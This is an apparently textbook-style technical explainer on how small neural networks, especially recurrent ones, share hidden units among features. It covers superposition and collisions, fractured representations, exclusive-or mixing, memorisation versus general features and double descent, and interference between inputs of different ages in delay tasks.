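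If two features favour the same unit with the same sign, each raises the other's output, and the resulting error pushes the weaker one off the unit. If their signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so no error pushes them apart and they keep sharing the unit. About half of all collisions are between features with opposite signs.

Counting the pairs of features that share a unit by chance is a version of the birthday problem. Twenty features form $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs. If each feature is assigned to one of 100 units at random, each pair shares a unit with probability 1/100, so the expected number of pairs that share a unit is $190/100 = 1.9$. About half of these pairs, or 0.95 on average, have opposite signs and survive training.

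| Features | Units | Expected colliding pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 20 | 100 | 1.9 | 87% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 71% |

Adding units reduces collisions slowly. Doubling the number of units halves the expected number of collisions, which roughly quadruples if the number of features doubles. In experiments with $n = 256$ features and $m$ between 256 and 4,096 units, the number of polysemantic units roughly followed the predicted $n^2/4m$. This formula gives 64 at the smallest width and 4 at the largest, even though the largest network has 16 units for every feature.

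Unlike the rotated pair, these features overlap. They point in opposite directions along one unit, so each has a capacity of 1/2 even though other units are unused, and no rotation can separate them.

The result probably depends on the training data. Each input contained only one active feature, so two features on the same unit never appeared together. If they did, they would cancel, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, so frequent co-occurrence should discourage sharing. But it might not undo sharing that has already happened, because turning one of the two directions by a small angle $\theta$ towards an empty unit reduces the error only in proportion to $\theta^2$, while the activity penalty rises in proportion to $\theta$. The experiments did not vary how often features occurred together, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

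Applying the result to recurrent networks is an uncertain inference. The hidden layer in these experiments had no activation function, so its units could be negative. Tanh units can also be negative, but ReLU units cannot, so two features can't share a ReLU unit by pushing it in opposite directions from zero. Many recurrent networks also train without an activity penalty.

Lecomte et al. find that noise in the units, like a penalty, can cause incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes a related effect of dropout, a training method that switches off random units. A feature that depends on one unit is lost whenever that unit is off, so spreading each feature over several units is safer. If 20 features each use 10 units out of 100, each unit is used by two features on average.

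### The path of training

In a rotation or a collision, each feature still has a single direction. Training can also produce several partial features where a person would expect one. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call the result a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle the same regularity, and entangled because changing one property also changes others that ought to be independent. For example, a recurrent network that detects whether two successive bits match would be fractured on a small scale if it used one unit for two zeros and another for two ones.

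One study compared pairs of small feedforward networks that draw the same image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the image. Each hidden unit's activity across the pixels also forms a picture, so you can see what each unit contributes.

The originals came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 images at a time and let them choose which to breed. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind the chosen images and occasionally added units. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent happened to produce an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to a standard layered form that computes exactly the same function. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps of gradient descent to reproduce the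 image.

The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their internal units differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained copy has 12 layers of irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink while leaving it recognisable as a skull. In the trained copy, changing a single weight produced only meaningless distortions. Networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side.

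A lack of units cannot explain the difference. The trained copy had the same architecture as the converted original, so it could have implemented the same orderly solution, but gradient descent found different weights.

A simple rotation of coordinates seems unlikely to explain why the trained network looks less orderly than the evolved one. When they re-expressed each layer along its principal components, the axes along which its activity varies most, the patterns became slightly tidier, but nowhere near as tidy as in the evolved network. They admit that principal components are only one of many possible sets of coordinates. They also varied the weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and again only the evolved skull changed in meaningful ways. The original networks mix unusual activation functions such as sines and Gaussians, but networks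 with only ReLUs were just as disorderly after training.

They suspect that the main cause is the order of learning. In the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and only later a skull, so the later features could build on the earlier ones. Gradient descent optimized for the final image from the start. Growth from small networks to larger ones may also have helped. However, they cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as explicit targets. It produced networks with more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

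The comparison is good evidence that two networks with the same outputs can differ enormously inside, but much weaker evidence about the cause. It covers three images and relies largely on visual inspection. The evolved networks differ from the trained ones in several ways at once, because people chose among them, they grew gradually and they had no target. Each trained network also saw every pixel of its single image, so it never had to use symmetry to predict unseen pixels. The paper suggests training one network on many skulls, which might unify how it represents the two sides or might just produce more fractures with a lower loss.

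*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in terms of interventions, arguing that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still disagree once someone changes their contents. This helps distinguish fracture from rotation. In a rotated linear network, adding a vector along the rotated feature direction has exactly the same effect as the corresponding edit in the unrotated network, whereas a fractured network may have no single direction that changes the whole regularity and nothing else.

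Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition and polysemantic units probably result from fractured and entangled circuitry. This can't explain every case of superposition, because toy models develop it when their only task is to copy independent features, which contain no larger regularity to fracture. None of the networks in the comparison was recurrent, so we can only guess whether small recurrent networks fracture in the same way.

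### When a task requires mixing

So far, sharing has looked like an accident or a defect, but some outputs are impossible without it. The exclusive-or of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose that some units depend only on $a$ and all the others only on $b$. A linear readout then has the form $F(a,b) = p(a) + q(b)$, and therefore

$$F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0).$$

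A threshold could detect exclusive-or only if both values on the left were below it and both values on the right were above it, but then the two sums could not be equal. Adding any number of units of the same kind does not help.

Rotating the state doesn't help either, because any linear mixture of $a$ and $b$ obeys the same equation. The mixing has to be non-linear. A third unit with value $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is enough:

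| $a$ | $b$ | Third unit | $a + b - 2 \times$ third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The argument applies directly to recurrent networks. If no unit combines the current bit with the previous one, a linear output cannot give their exclusive-or at any width. Three units can do it if one of them stores the current bit for use at the next step:

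$$m_t = x_t, \quad u_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - m_{t-1}), \quad v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(m_{t-1} - x_t), \quad y_t = u_t + v_t .$$

Elman's network needed this same calculation to predict every third bit. The unit $u_t$ looks mixed to someone who tests for "current bit" and "previous bit", but like a single clean feature to someone who tests for "the input has just switched on". Whether a unit counts as polysemantic can therefore depend on which concepts a person tests for.

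Neuroscientists use the term *mixed selectivity* for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats this as another name for polysemanticity, but Shi and colleagues distinguish the two. The claimed advantage of mixed selectivity is that it increases the number of dimensions along which activity varies between task conditions, not the number of features a layer can store. The exclusive-or example supports the distinction because it requires mixing even when there are far more units than features.

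With only $a$ and $b$, the four input combinations lie at the corners of a square. A linear readout can produce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no labellings of these corners, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. The third unit lifts one corner out of the plane, which makes all 16 possible.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013), whose study Shi and colleagues summarise, looked for this effect in recordings from the prefrontal cortex. The recorded neurons reached the maximum possible dimension, but a simulated population with the same noise and no mixing did not. The researchers had to enlarge the recorded population by resampling to get this result, so it is an estimate for a larger population than the one they measured.

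Engineers exploit the same effect in echo state networks, which Sharma describes as recurrent networks with fixed, random recurrent weights. Training adjusts only the output weights, yet the networks can produce a wide range of outputs because their untrained units already combine past and present inputs in many non-linear ways. This mixing also means that a person who inspects the units one by one will learn very little.

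Mixing can make the original inputs harder to recover. With only the two units $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, the sum still gives the exclusive-or, but inputs of $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both leave the state at zero, so no decoder can tell them apart. Orhan and Ma (2015) studied this loss in a model where noisy neurons respond to an average of two stimuli. Halving the neurons' gain reduced the accuracy of recovering each stimulus less than mixing did. Their analysis covers linear and unbiased decoders, so a decoder with a ReLU and a negative offset might do better.

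Mixed units also make it harder to generalise from a few examples. Suppose the training data contain every combination except $(1, 1)$. With only $a$ and $b$, a linear readout that fits the other three must output $F(0,1) + F(1,0) - F(0,0)$ for $(1, 1)$. The third unit is zero in all three training examples, so they don't constrain its output weight. Gradient descent without weight decay leaves that weight at its random starting value, so the network's output for $(1, 1)$ depends partly on chance.

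## How the amount of training data changes what is stored

A weight that doesn't affect the network's output on any training example keeps its random initial value, as the third unit's output weight did when the data omitted $(1, 1)$. With few examples, this can happen to many of a network's weights. A small training set can also change what the directions in a layer represent, because the network may use a direction for each example instead of for each property that examples share. The clearest examples of this come from feedforward networks trained to copy their inputs, and there is less evidence from recurrent networks.

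### One direction per example

Elhage and colleagues drew new random inputs throughout training, so their networks had nothing to memorise. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same ReLU copying network on a fixed set of $T$ examples. Each example had 10,000 features, each of which was absent with probability 0.999 and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. They rescaled every example to length 1, and the network compressed it into a two-dimensional layer. Each run made 50,000 updates on the whole training set, with mild weight decay. The network had no recurrence, and each example was a single vector.

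The average example contains ten active features. Two examples share $10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.01$ features on average, so about 99% of pairs share none and are orthogonal.

With few training examples, the directions of the 10,000 features were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the $T$ examples formed a regular polygon with $T$ corners. A *data-point feature* is a direction that stands for one memorised training example rather than a property shared by many examples.

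A memorising solution is easy to build by hand if no two examples share a feature. Place vectors $v_1, \dots, v_T$ evenly around a circle of radius $r$. If feature $k$ has value $x_k$ in example $i$, let its direction be $x_k v_i$. The hidden vector of example $i$ is then $\sum_k x_k^2\, v_i = v_i$, because the example has length 1. When the input is example $j$, the score of feature $k$ is $x_k\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$. An offset of $-(r^2-1)\,x_k$ makes the output exactly $x_k$ when $j = i$. For any other example the output is zero as long as

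$$r^2\,\big(1 - \cos(360^\circ/T)\big) \ge 1 .$$

The circle therefore has to grow with the training set. Henighan and colleagues note that, with unlimited numerical precision, such a network could memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length. In practice, weight decay limits the length of the vectors, and the trained networks' vectors were longest at around 30 examples.

In this solution, all ten or so features of an example lie along a single line. Their directions show which example they came from but not how they differ from one another, so a plot of the feature directions looks disordered.

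To measure how much of the layer each example gets, Henighan and colleagues define the dimensionality of a training example with hidden vector $h_i$ as

$$D_{X_i} = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2},$$

where $\hat h_i$ is $h_i$ rescaled to length 1. This is the feature capacity defined earlier, with examples in place of features, so the values again add up to at most $m$, the width of the layer. If $T$ examples share the whole layer equally, each gets $m/T$. For a polygon we can check this directly. The squared cosines of $T$ evenly spaced angles add up to $T/2$ when $T$ is at least 3, so the denominator is $r^2 T/2$ and the dimensionality is $2/T$.

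| Examples | Angle between neighbours | Smallest radius that works | Dimensionality of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 18° | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 22.5 | 0.02 |

With small training sets, the dimensionality of each example matched the predicted $m/T$. With many thousands of examples, the network instead represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. The hidden vectors of the examples also formed a pentagon, because most examples contained at most one of the five features. Each of the five had a dimensionality somewhat below the expected 2/5, probably because the other 9,995 features each add a little to the denominator of the dimensionality formula.

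### A peak in the test loss

Between the two arrangements, neither the features nor the examples formed a recognisable shape, and the loss on new examples was higher than on either side. In *double descent*, test loss falls, rises and then falls again. The term usually describes what happens as the number of weights grows, but the same pattern can occur as the training set grows, so that more data makes the network worse for a while. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back to about three decades before the 2019 paper that made it famous, and notes that it also occurs in linear models.

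Henighan and colleagues trained four networks on different random examples for each dataset size, and the peak remained when they averaged the results. It also appeared when they varied the width of the layer along with the number of examples. In networks with four hidden dimensions, longer training and weaker weight decay each raised the peak, and a hundredfold increase in weight decay removed it.

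The effect on the loss is small. Every example has a squared length of 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1. The loss at the peak was about 1.01, slightly worse than that. Even a network that recovered five features perfectly would have a loss of about 0.9995, because five features account for only 1/2,000 of the average squared length. With two dimensions, the arrangement is visible, but the network has very little room to generalise.

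Two outside researchers repeated the work, and their comments appear alongside the paper. Adam Jermyn found the same three ranges of training-set size, but with different boundaries. His networks began to learn general features at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original. Their test loss peaked at 5,000 in the middle range. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features, each present 1% of the time, and again found double descent, including with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers.

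The peak may matter less in ordinary practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is no longer expected under common practices such as stopping training early, which may be why it rarely appears in studies of how language models scale. This is consistent with Henighan and colleagues' finding that the peak depends on weight decay and training time. Double descent is more likely to appear in small recurrent networks trained for thousands of passes over a few sequences.

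### How often a feature has to occur

Jermyn also asked what determines when a network starts to learn general features. Across networks trained with very different feature frequencies, general features appeared once each had occurred roughly ten times. This fits the hypothesis that a network can only tell features apart once each has occurred several times alongside different features, which predicts a change at a fixed number of occurrences per feature. Another hypothesis was that the change happens when the weight decay penalty on the polygon becomes too large. In that case stronger weight decay should make the change happen earlier, but it did not.

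At a frequency of 0.001, ten occurrences correspond to 10,000 examples. The boundaries of 5,000 and 20,000 examples correspond to 5 and 20 occurrences, so the figure of ten is accurate to within about a factor of two. The pattern was also less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

Repeating whole examples in the training data can make a network store those examples in place of general features. When Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples and one of them appeared five times, the pentagon in the hidden layer contained that example and four general features. With more than five repeated examples, the layer held five of them and no general features.

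A rough calculation gives the number of repeats needed. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is present, $N$ the number of features and $A$ the gain from reproducing one active feature correctly. A feature occurs about $Tp$ times, so learning it is worth about $A\,Tp$. An example contains about $Np$ features, so memorising one that appears $R$ times is worth about $A\,RNp$. Memorising wins when

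$$R > T/N$$

up to a constant factor, whatever the value of $p$. In the experiments the boundary lay near $0.4\,T/N$ for larger values of $T/N$, while smaller training sets required more repeats than that. If this carries over to recurrent networks, a few duplicated sequences in a small training set could take up directions that general features would otherwise have. Nobody seems to have checked.

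### Memorising was still the better fit

The disordered middle range worried the original team because features there might not have been linear directions at all. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a collection of preliminary notes from the AI company's interpretability team, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan reported that the disorder was mostly an artefact of gradient descent failing to find good solutions in two dimensions. When they trained networks with a range of learning rates, a memorising solution had the lowest training loss for every training set up to about 500,000 examples. General features fit the training data better only for larger sets.

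The memorising solution changed as the training set grew. At 1,000 examples, each one shares a feature with about ten others, so the network can no longer treat them all as unrelated. From around this size, the best solutions assigned directions to clusters of examples that shared features, and these gradually replaced the directions for single examples.

This is compatible with the rule of ten occurrences, which describes roughly when ordinary training ended up with general features. General features became the best available fit only at 500,000 examples, where each feature occurs about 500 times, and this was tested at only one feature frequency. Between 10 and 500 occurrences, a network generalises only because training doesn't find a memorising solution with a lower loss. Someone who trains many copies and keeps the one with the lowest training loss could therefore select for memorisation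 unintentionally.

Failed optimisation probably doesn't explain the whole peak in test loss, because the peak also occurs at four dimensions, where training was much more reliable. Anthropic also expects such failures to be rarer in wider networks. The team asks readers to treat these notes like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting, so the figure of 500,000 deserves less weight than the general point.

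### Looking for memorised examples

Data-point features have one advantage for anyone reading a network: the experimenter knows what the examples are, which is rarely true of the features. Chris Olah used this in a comment on the paper. He took a feedforward network with 512 hidden units, trained on images of handwritten digits, and gave each image the highest dimensionality it has along any direction $v$:

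$$D_i^* = \max_v \frac{(v \cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j (v \cdot h_j)^2} = h_i^\top \Big(\sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i .$$

The expression on the right, which holds when the sum is invertible, is the leverage statistic from regression. Most images had similar values, but a few, mostly strange-looking digits, had values almost 100 times higher. Olah took this as suggestive but inconclusive evidence that the network had memorised these digits as special cases. Hobbhahn reproduced the result with small deviations.

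The same calculation works on the final hidden states of a recurrent network, but with small training sets the values can't differ much between sequences. Each value is at most 1, and they add up to at most the number of units. With 100 units and 500 sequences, the average is 0.2 if the states span all 100 dimensions, so no sequence can have a value more than five times the average. With 80 sequences whose states are linearly independent, every value is exactly 1, so the measure can't distinguish one sequence from another.

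### Inputs that always occur together

There is a simpler effect of small training sets that applies to recurrent networks directly and needs no experiment. Write $z_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b$ for the sum inside the activation function, and let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_t$. This error vector includes the effect of $z_t$ on all later outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient for the input weights is

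$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_x} = \sum_{\text{sequences}} \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^\top .$$

Column $i$ of $W_x$, which we can call $w_i$, is the direction that input $i$ adds before the activation function. Its gradient is the sum of $\delta_t\, x_{t,i}$. If inputs $i$ and $j$ have the same value at every step of every training sequence, their gradients are the same sum, and each update moves both columns by the same amount. The difference between them never changes. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$, with learning rate $\eta$, multiplies the difference by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each update, so after $\tau$ updates

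$$w_i - w_j = (1 - \eta\lambda)^{\tau}\,\big(w_i^{(0)} - w_j^{(0)}\big).$$

This formula does not include the training data, so any difference between the two directions comes from the random initialisation. The argument holds for small random batches and for the Adam optimiser with decoupled weight decay, because identical gradients produce identical steps. It also holds for the input matrices of GRUs and LSTMs. The argument fails if individual inputs are randomly switched off during training.

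Consider a network with two units that receives a light, a tone and a lever press as separate inputs, and has to report at the end whether a signal occurred. The training set has four sequences:

| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and tone | Nothing | Press | 1 |
| 2 | Nothing | Light and tone | Nothing | 1 |
| 3 | Press | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| 4 | Press | Press | Nothing | 0 |

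Suppose that the light's column starts at $(0.10, -0.05)$ and the tone's at $(-0.06, 0.08)$, pointing in nearly opposite directions. If training without weight decay adds $(0.90, 0.40)$ to the light's column, it must add the same to the tone's. The columns then end at $(1.00, 0.35)$ and $(0.84, 0.48)$, about 10 degrees apart. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.01, 10,000 updates would shrink the difference between the columns to 37% of its starting size. If their midpoint stayed the same, the angle would be about 4 degrees. But weight decay is slow, and the schedule that Henighan and colleagues used would leave 78% of such a difference in place.

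No decoder trained on these four sequences can separate the light from the tone, because the two concepts have identical labels at every step. Suppose we fit a reading along the sum of the two columns and scale it to 1 when both are present. It gives 0.52 on a new sequence that begins with the light alone and 0.48 on one that begins with the tone alone. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would look like a working light detector, but training the network from another random start could just as easily have made it a tone detector. Training the network several times from different starts would reveal this, as would testing the reading on sequences in which the two signals don't always occur together.

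The same algebra extends beyond identical pairs to any fixed combination of inputs that is zero throughout the training set, such as one input minus the sum of two others. The gradient along that combination is also zero. The simplest case is an input that never occurs, whose column stays at its initial value or decays.

This is common when inputs are rare. If a training set has 500 steps and 100 yes-or-no inputs, each independently active at one step in 500 on average, about 37 of the inputs never occur and about 37 occur exactly once. Among those that occur once, an average of 1.3 pairs occur at the same step. Real inputs are often correlated, which makes such coincidences more frequent.

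When two inputs nearly always occur together, the network has little data for learning the difference between them. The gradients for their columns of the input weight matrix differ only by the terms from steps where one input is present without the other. If only three of 500 training sequences contain such steps, the network has to learn the difference from those three, and it could get them right by memorising them.

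*Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) studies networks whose recurrent matrix is simple enough to summarise with a few overlaps between weight vectors. Some of these overlaps have no effect on the output, but in non-linear networks they can keep values that depend on earlier training. Two networks with the same start and the same final task can therefore differ if they were trained on different tasks before it. This mechanism is different from identical updates, but it is another reason not to assume that everything in the weights reflects the current training data.

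### From separate sequences to shared states

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) describes the closest recurrent counterpart to the shift from storing examples to storing general features. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The training set contained all 2,046 sequences of up to 10 bits. At each stage of training, they counted the distinct hidden states the sequences produced and recorded the transitions between them.

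Early in training, the network had few distinct states because its initial weights were small. The states then multiplied into a complete tree, in which every training sequence had its own state. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. When only a finite set remained, the network became correct on sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000.

Merging happens without any penalty that rewards it. Suppose that two sequences have nearby hidden states and the same correct output, and that only one of them currently produces it. Nearby states give similar outputs, so moving the wrong state towards the right one reduces the error. In van Rossem and Saxe's simplified model, two states merge only if they require the same output after every continuation in the training data and

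$$N\,G^{\,k-\ell} > C .$$

Here $N$ is the number of continuations, $k$ the length of the shortest one and $\ell$ the length of the shorter of the two sequences. $G$ is the factor by which the untrained recurrence shrinks distances between states, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. More data raises $N$. With $G$ below 1 and $k = 0$, longer sequences and smaller initial weights make the condition easier to satisfy. States that belong to short sequences may never merge. In the trained network, 103,460 pairs merged, and within each pair all future outputs matched.

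The tree loosely resembles a set of data-point features, since each training sequence has its own state. Van Rossem and Saxe tracked which states coincided but did not measure the angles between them, so nobody knows whether the states in their 100-unit network formed anything like a polygon. Their model also assumes the network is flexible enough to move any state freely, which is more plausible with 100 units than with 5.

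By the end of the tree stage, the network's output weights already correctly identify every training sequence as odd or even. A decoder's perfect accuracy on those sequences therefore doesn't show whether the merger has happened. The hidden states share one direction for the concept only if the network has stopped treating sequences separately, and longer sequences are needed to test whether it has.

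Training on more short sequences doesn't always help a network generalize to longer ones. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) includes a proof that a network whose recurrent state drifts with input length can fit every training sequence up to some length and still fail on longer sequences. A finite set of states rules out this drift, which is why the merger matters so much for parity.

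### How much a network can memorise

Whether a training set counts as small depends on how many bits the network has to store to fit it. ReLU networks reached only about 3.5 bits per weight in the experiments of Collins and colleagues, so the earlier average of 5 is too high for them. At 3.5 bits per weight, the 100-unit network could memorise about 42,000 random labels instead of 60,000.

Later work on transformers gives similar numbers. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight for models trained on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83. On ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead of memorising. Double descent began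 when the information in the training set exceeded the model's capacity.

If the same holds for recurrent networks, the training objective matters as much as the number of sequences. Storing one yes-or-no label for each of 500 sequences takes about 1% of the network's capacity, so the network can keep memorising. If those sequences have 20 steps, with 10 yes-or-no inputs at each step, a network trained to predict each next input could have to store up to 95,000 bits to memorise them, more than twice its capacity. The true figure would be lower because real sequences are more predictable than random ones, but training a small network to predict its inputs is still a simple way to make memorisation harder.

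Assuming a fixed number of bits per weight may be too simple. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) again found storage roughly proportional to the number of weights in very small models. But *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that one-layer transformers needed fewer weights per random fact as the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920. The departure from simpler scaling laws only became clear above about 6,000 facts. These results don't change the conclusion for a network with a hundredfold surplus.

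A model can fail to memorise all of its training data even when it has the capacity to do so. In *Capacity Matters* (2025), a transformer memorised 46,811 rows of a 50,000-row dataset and 86,776 rows of a 100,000-row dataset, so it clearly had room for the rows it missed in the smaller one. It is unclear why it missed them.

Small recurrent networks show a milder version of this. *ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026) trained two-layer GRUs and LSTMs with 128 units per layer on repeating patterns of up to 365 symbols. Such a pattern contains at most about 1,100 bits, and the GRUs had around 150,000 weights. Each network then had to continue the pattern for 100 symbols from its own predictions. GRUs did so perfectly in 92.5% of runs and LSTMs in 88.7%, against 61.3% for a much larger transformer. The test is strict, since a network that is right 99.9% of the time at each step would complete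 100 steps without error only about 90% of the time. The study kept the length of the training sequence fixed and measured only outputs, so it doesn't show how memorisation changes with more data or how it affects the hidden state.

Other recurrent designs can store far more patterns than they have units. The classical Hopfield network, a recurrent network that recalls stored patterns by settling into them, holds about 0.14 random patterns per unit. In *Geometric and dynamical analysis of attractor boundaries and storage limits* (2026), a 100-unit version trained with a kernel method recalled a repeating sequence of 1,600 random patterns, or 16 per unit. Kernel methods generally keep a coefficient for every stored pattern, so the number of adjustable values grows with the data. The 16-per-unit figure therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary network with a fixed number of weights.

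### What memorised states look like

A network can memorise its training examples and still keep concepts that a person can read from its hidden states. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network with 50 hidden units that memorised 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Images of the same digit had distinct but overlapping hidden states, and a classifier could still identify the digit from those states with high accuracy. The networks that produced Henighan and colleagues' polygons had no such groups to preserve, because their training examples were nearly all unrelated.

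*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) makes a stronger case against treating memorisation as a lookup table. The sequence models in its experiments arranged memorised facts in a geometric pattern even when nothing apparent in the training data, architecture or optimiser favoured that pattern. Storing one direction per example is therefore best treated as the extreme case, where the examples have nothing in common.

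Deep feedforward networks can also store general and memorised information in different layers. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) gave some training images random labels. The networks first learned features that classified many of these images by their true class, and memorised the random labels later. They memorised mainly in the last layers, and restoring those layers' weights to their earlier values recovered much of the ability to generalise.

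A recurrent network with one hidden layer has less room for this separation. It applies the same $W_h$ at every step, so weights that memorise one sequence also affect all the others. Only the output matrix $W_y$ is separate, and it can memorise only what the hidden states already distinguish. Training on few sequences also leaves few hidden states to study, so a probe can overfit its labels, and a sparse autoencoder, which learns feature directions without labels, may have too little data.

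## How memory over time crowds the hidden state

A recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by $W_h$ at every step, so the direction that represents an input changes as the input ages. To remember the last four values of even a single input, the network has to keep four directions apart. Sharma and colleagues call overlap between these directions *temporal superposition*. They call overlap between different inputs, the kind that feedforward toy models show, *spatial superposition*. Their experiments all used recurrent networks, so this part of the theory needs the least inference.

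### One direction for each age

Take a recurrence without an activation function and substitute the update into itself:

$$h_t = W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} = W_x x_t + W_h W_x x_{t-1} + W_h^2 h_{t-2} = \dots = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W_h^s W_x\, x_{t-s}.$$

The *age* $s$ of an input is the number of steps since it arrived. If the network receives one number per step, $W_x is a single column, and an input of age $s$ lies along the direction $w_s = W_h^s W_x$. The state is a weighted sum of these directions, one for each step so far.

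Sharma and colleagues trained networks on the *k-delay task*, in which the correct output at every step is the input from $k$ steps earlier. At $k = 0$ this is the copying task of the feedforward toy models. For larger $k$, the network must output the input from $k$ steps earlier while storing the $k$ inputs that came after it for later steps. Older inputs are no longer needed and can only interfere with the ones that are.

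A network with one input and $k+1$ units needs no superposition to recall the input from $k$ steps earlier. The first unit takes the current input, and at each step $W_h$ moves each unit's value to the next unit and drops the last value. Shi and colleagues count $d(k+1)$ combinations of input and age that a network with $d$ inputs must hold. The 100-unit network with 10 inputs can therefore keep them all separate for delays of up to 9 steps. At longer delays some directions must overlap, however many weights the network has.

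### Two kinds of interference

Most of the experiments used a network with two units, so that the directions fit on a plane. Suppose $k = 3$, a new input lies along $(1, 0)$, and $W_h$ turns the state by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 0.7 of its length at every step. The output is the inner product of the state with a readout vector $w_y$. The readout must be $(0, -2.92)$ to give an output of 1 for an input of 1 at age 3.

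| Age | Direction | Output | Output after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0, 0.70) | −2.04 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.49, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, −0.34) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.24, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.17) | −0.49 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.12, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | (0, −0.08) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

*Projection interference* occurs when an input of the wrong age has a non-zero inner product with the readout. Here an input of age 1 produces an output of −2.04, which a ReLU removes, but an input of age 7 produces 0.24, which the ReLU lets through.

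*Composition interference* occurs when several inputs add up to a state like one a different input would produce. If inputs of 1 are present at ages 1 and 3, the state is $(0, 0.36)$. A single input of 0.51 at age 1 gives the same state, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. The output before the ReLU is $1 - 2.04 = -1.04$, so the network outputs 0 when it should output 1.

### Four terms in the loss

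For a network without activation functions, Sharma and colleagues derived how much each kind of interference costs. Assume that an input is present with probability $p$ at each step, independently of all other steps, and that its value when present has mean $\mu$ and average square $\nu$. Write $g_s = w_y \cdot w_s$ for the output that an input of 1 produces at age $s$. The expected squared error at any step after the first $k$ is

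$$\underbrace{p\nu\,(g_k - 1)^2}_{\text{task error}} \;+\; \underbrace{p\nu \sum_{s \ne k} g_s^2}_{\text{projection interference}} \;-\; \underbrace{2p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \ne k} g_s}_{\text{mean correction}} \;+\; \underbrace{p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \ne s'} g_s\, g_{s'}}_{\text{composition interference}} .$$

The task error is zero when the readout returns the input of age $k$ at full strength. Projection interference penalises every other age that reaches the output, whether its contribution is positive or negative. The mean correction arises because these networks have no output offset, and adding one removes the term. Without an offset, if inputs are positive on average, some positive interference helps the output match the average target. The composition term is lower when two ages push the output in opposite directions, which favours spreading the directions out.

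With values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and inputs present 10% of the time, the spiral in the table has these costs under a linear readout:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Task error | 0 |
| Projection interference | 0.149 |
| Mean correction | 0.012 |
| Composition interference | −0.009 |
| Total | 0.152 |
| Always output 0 | 0.033 |

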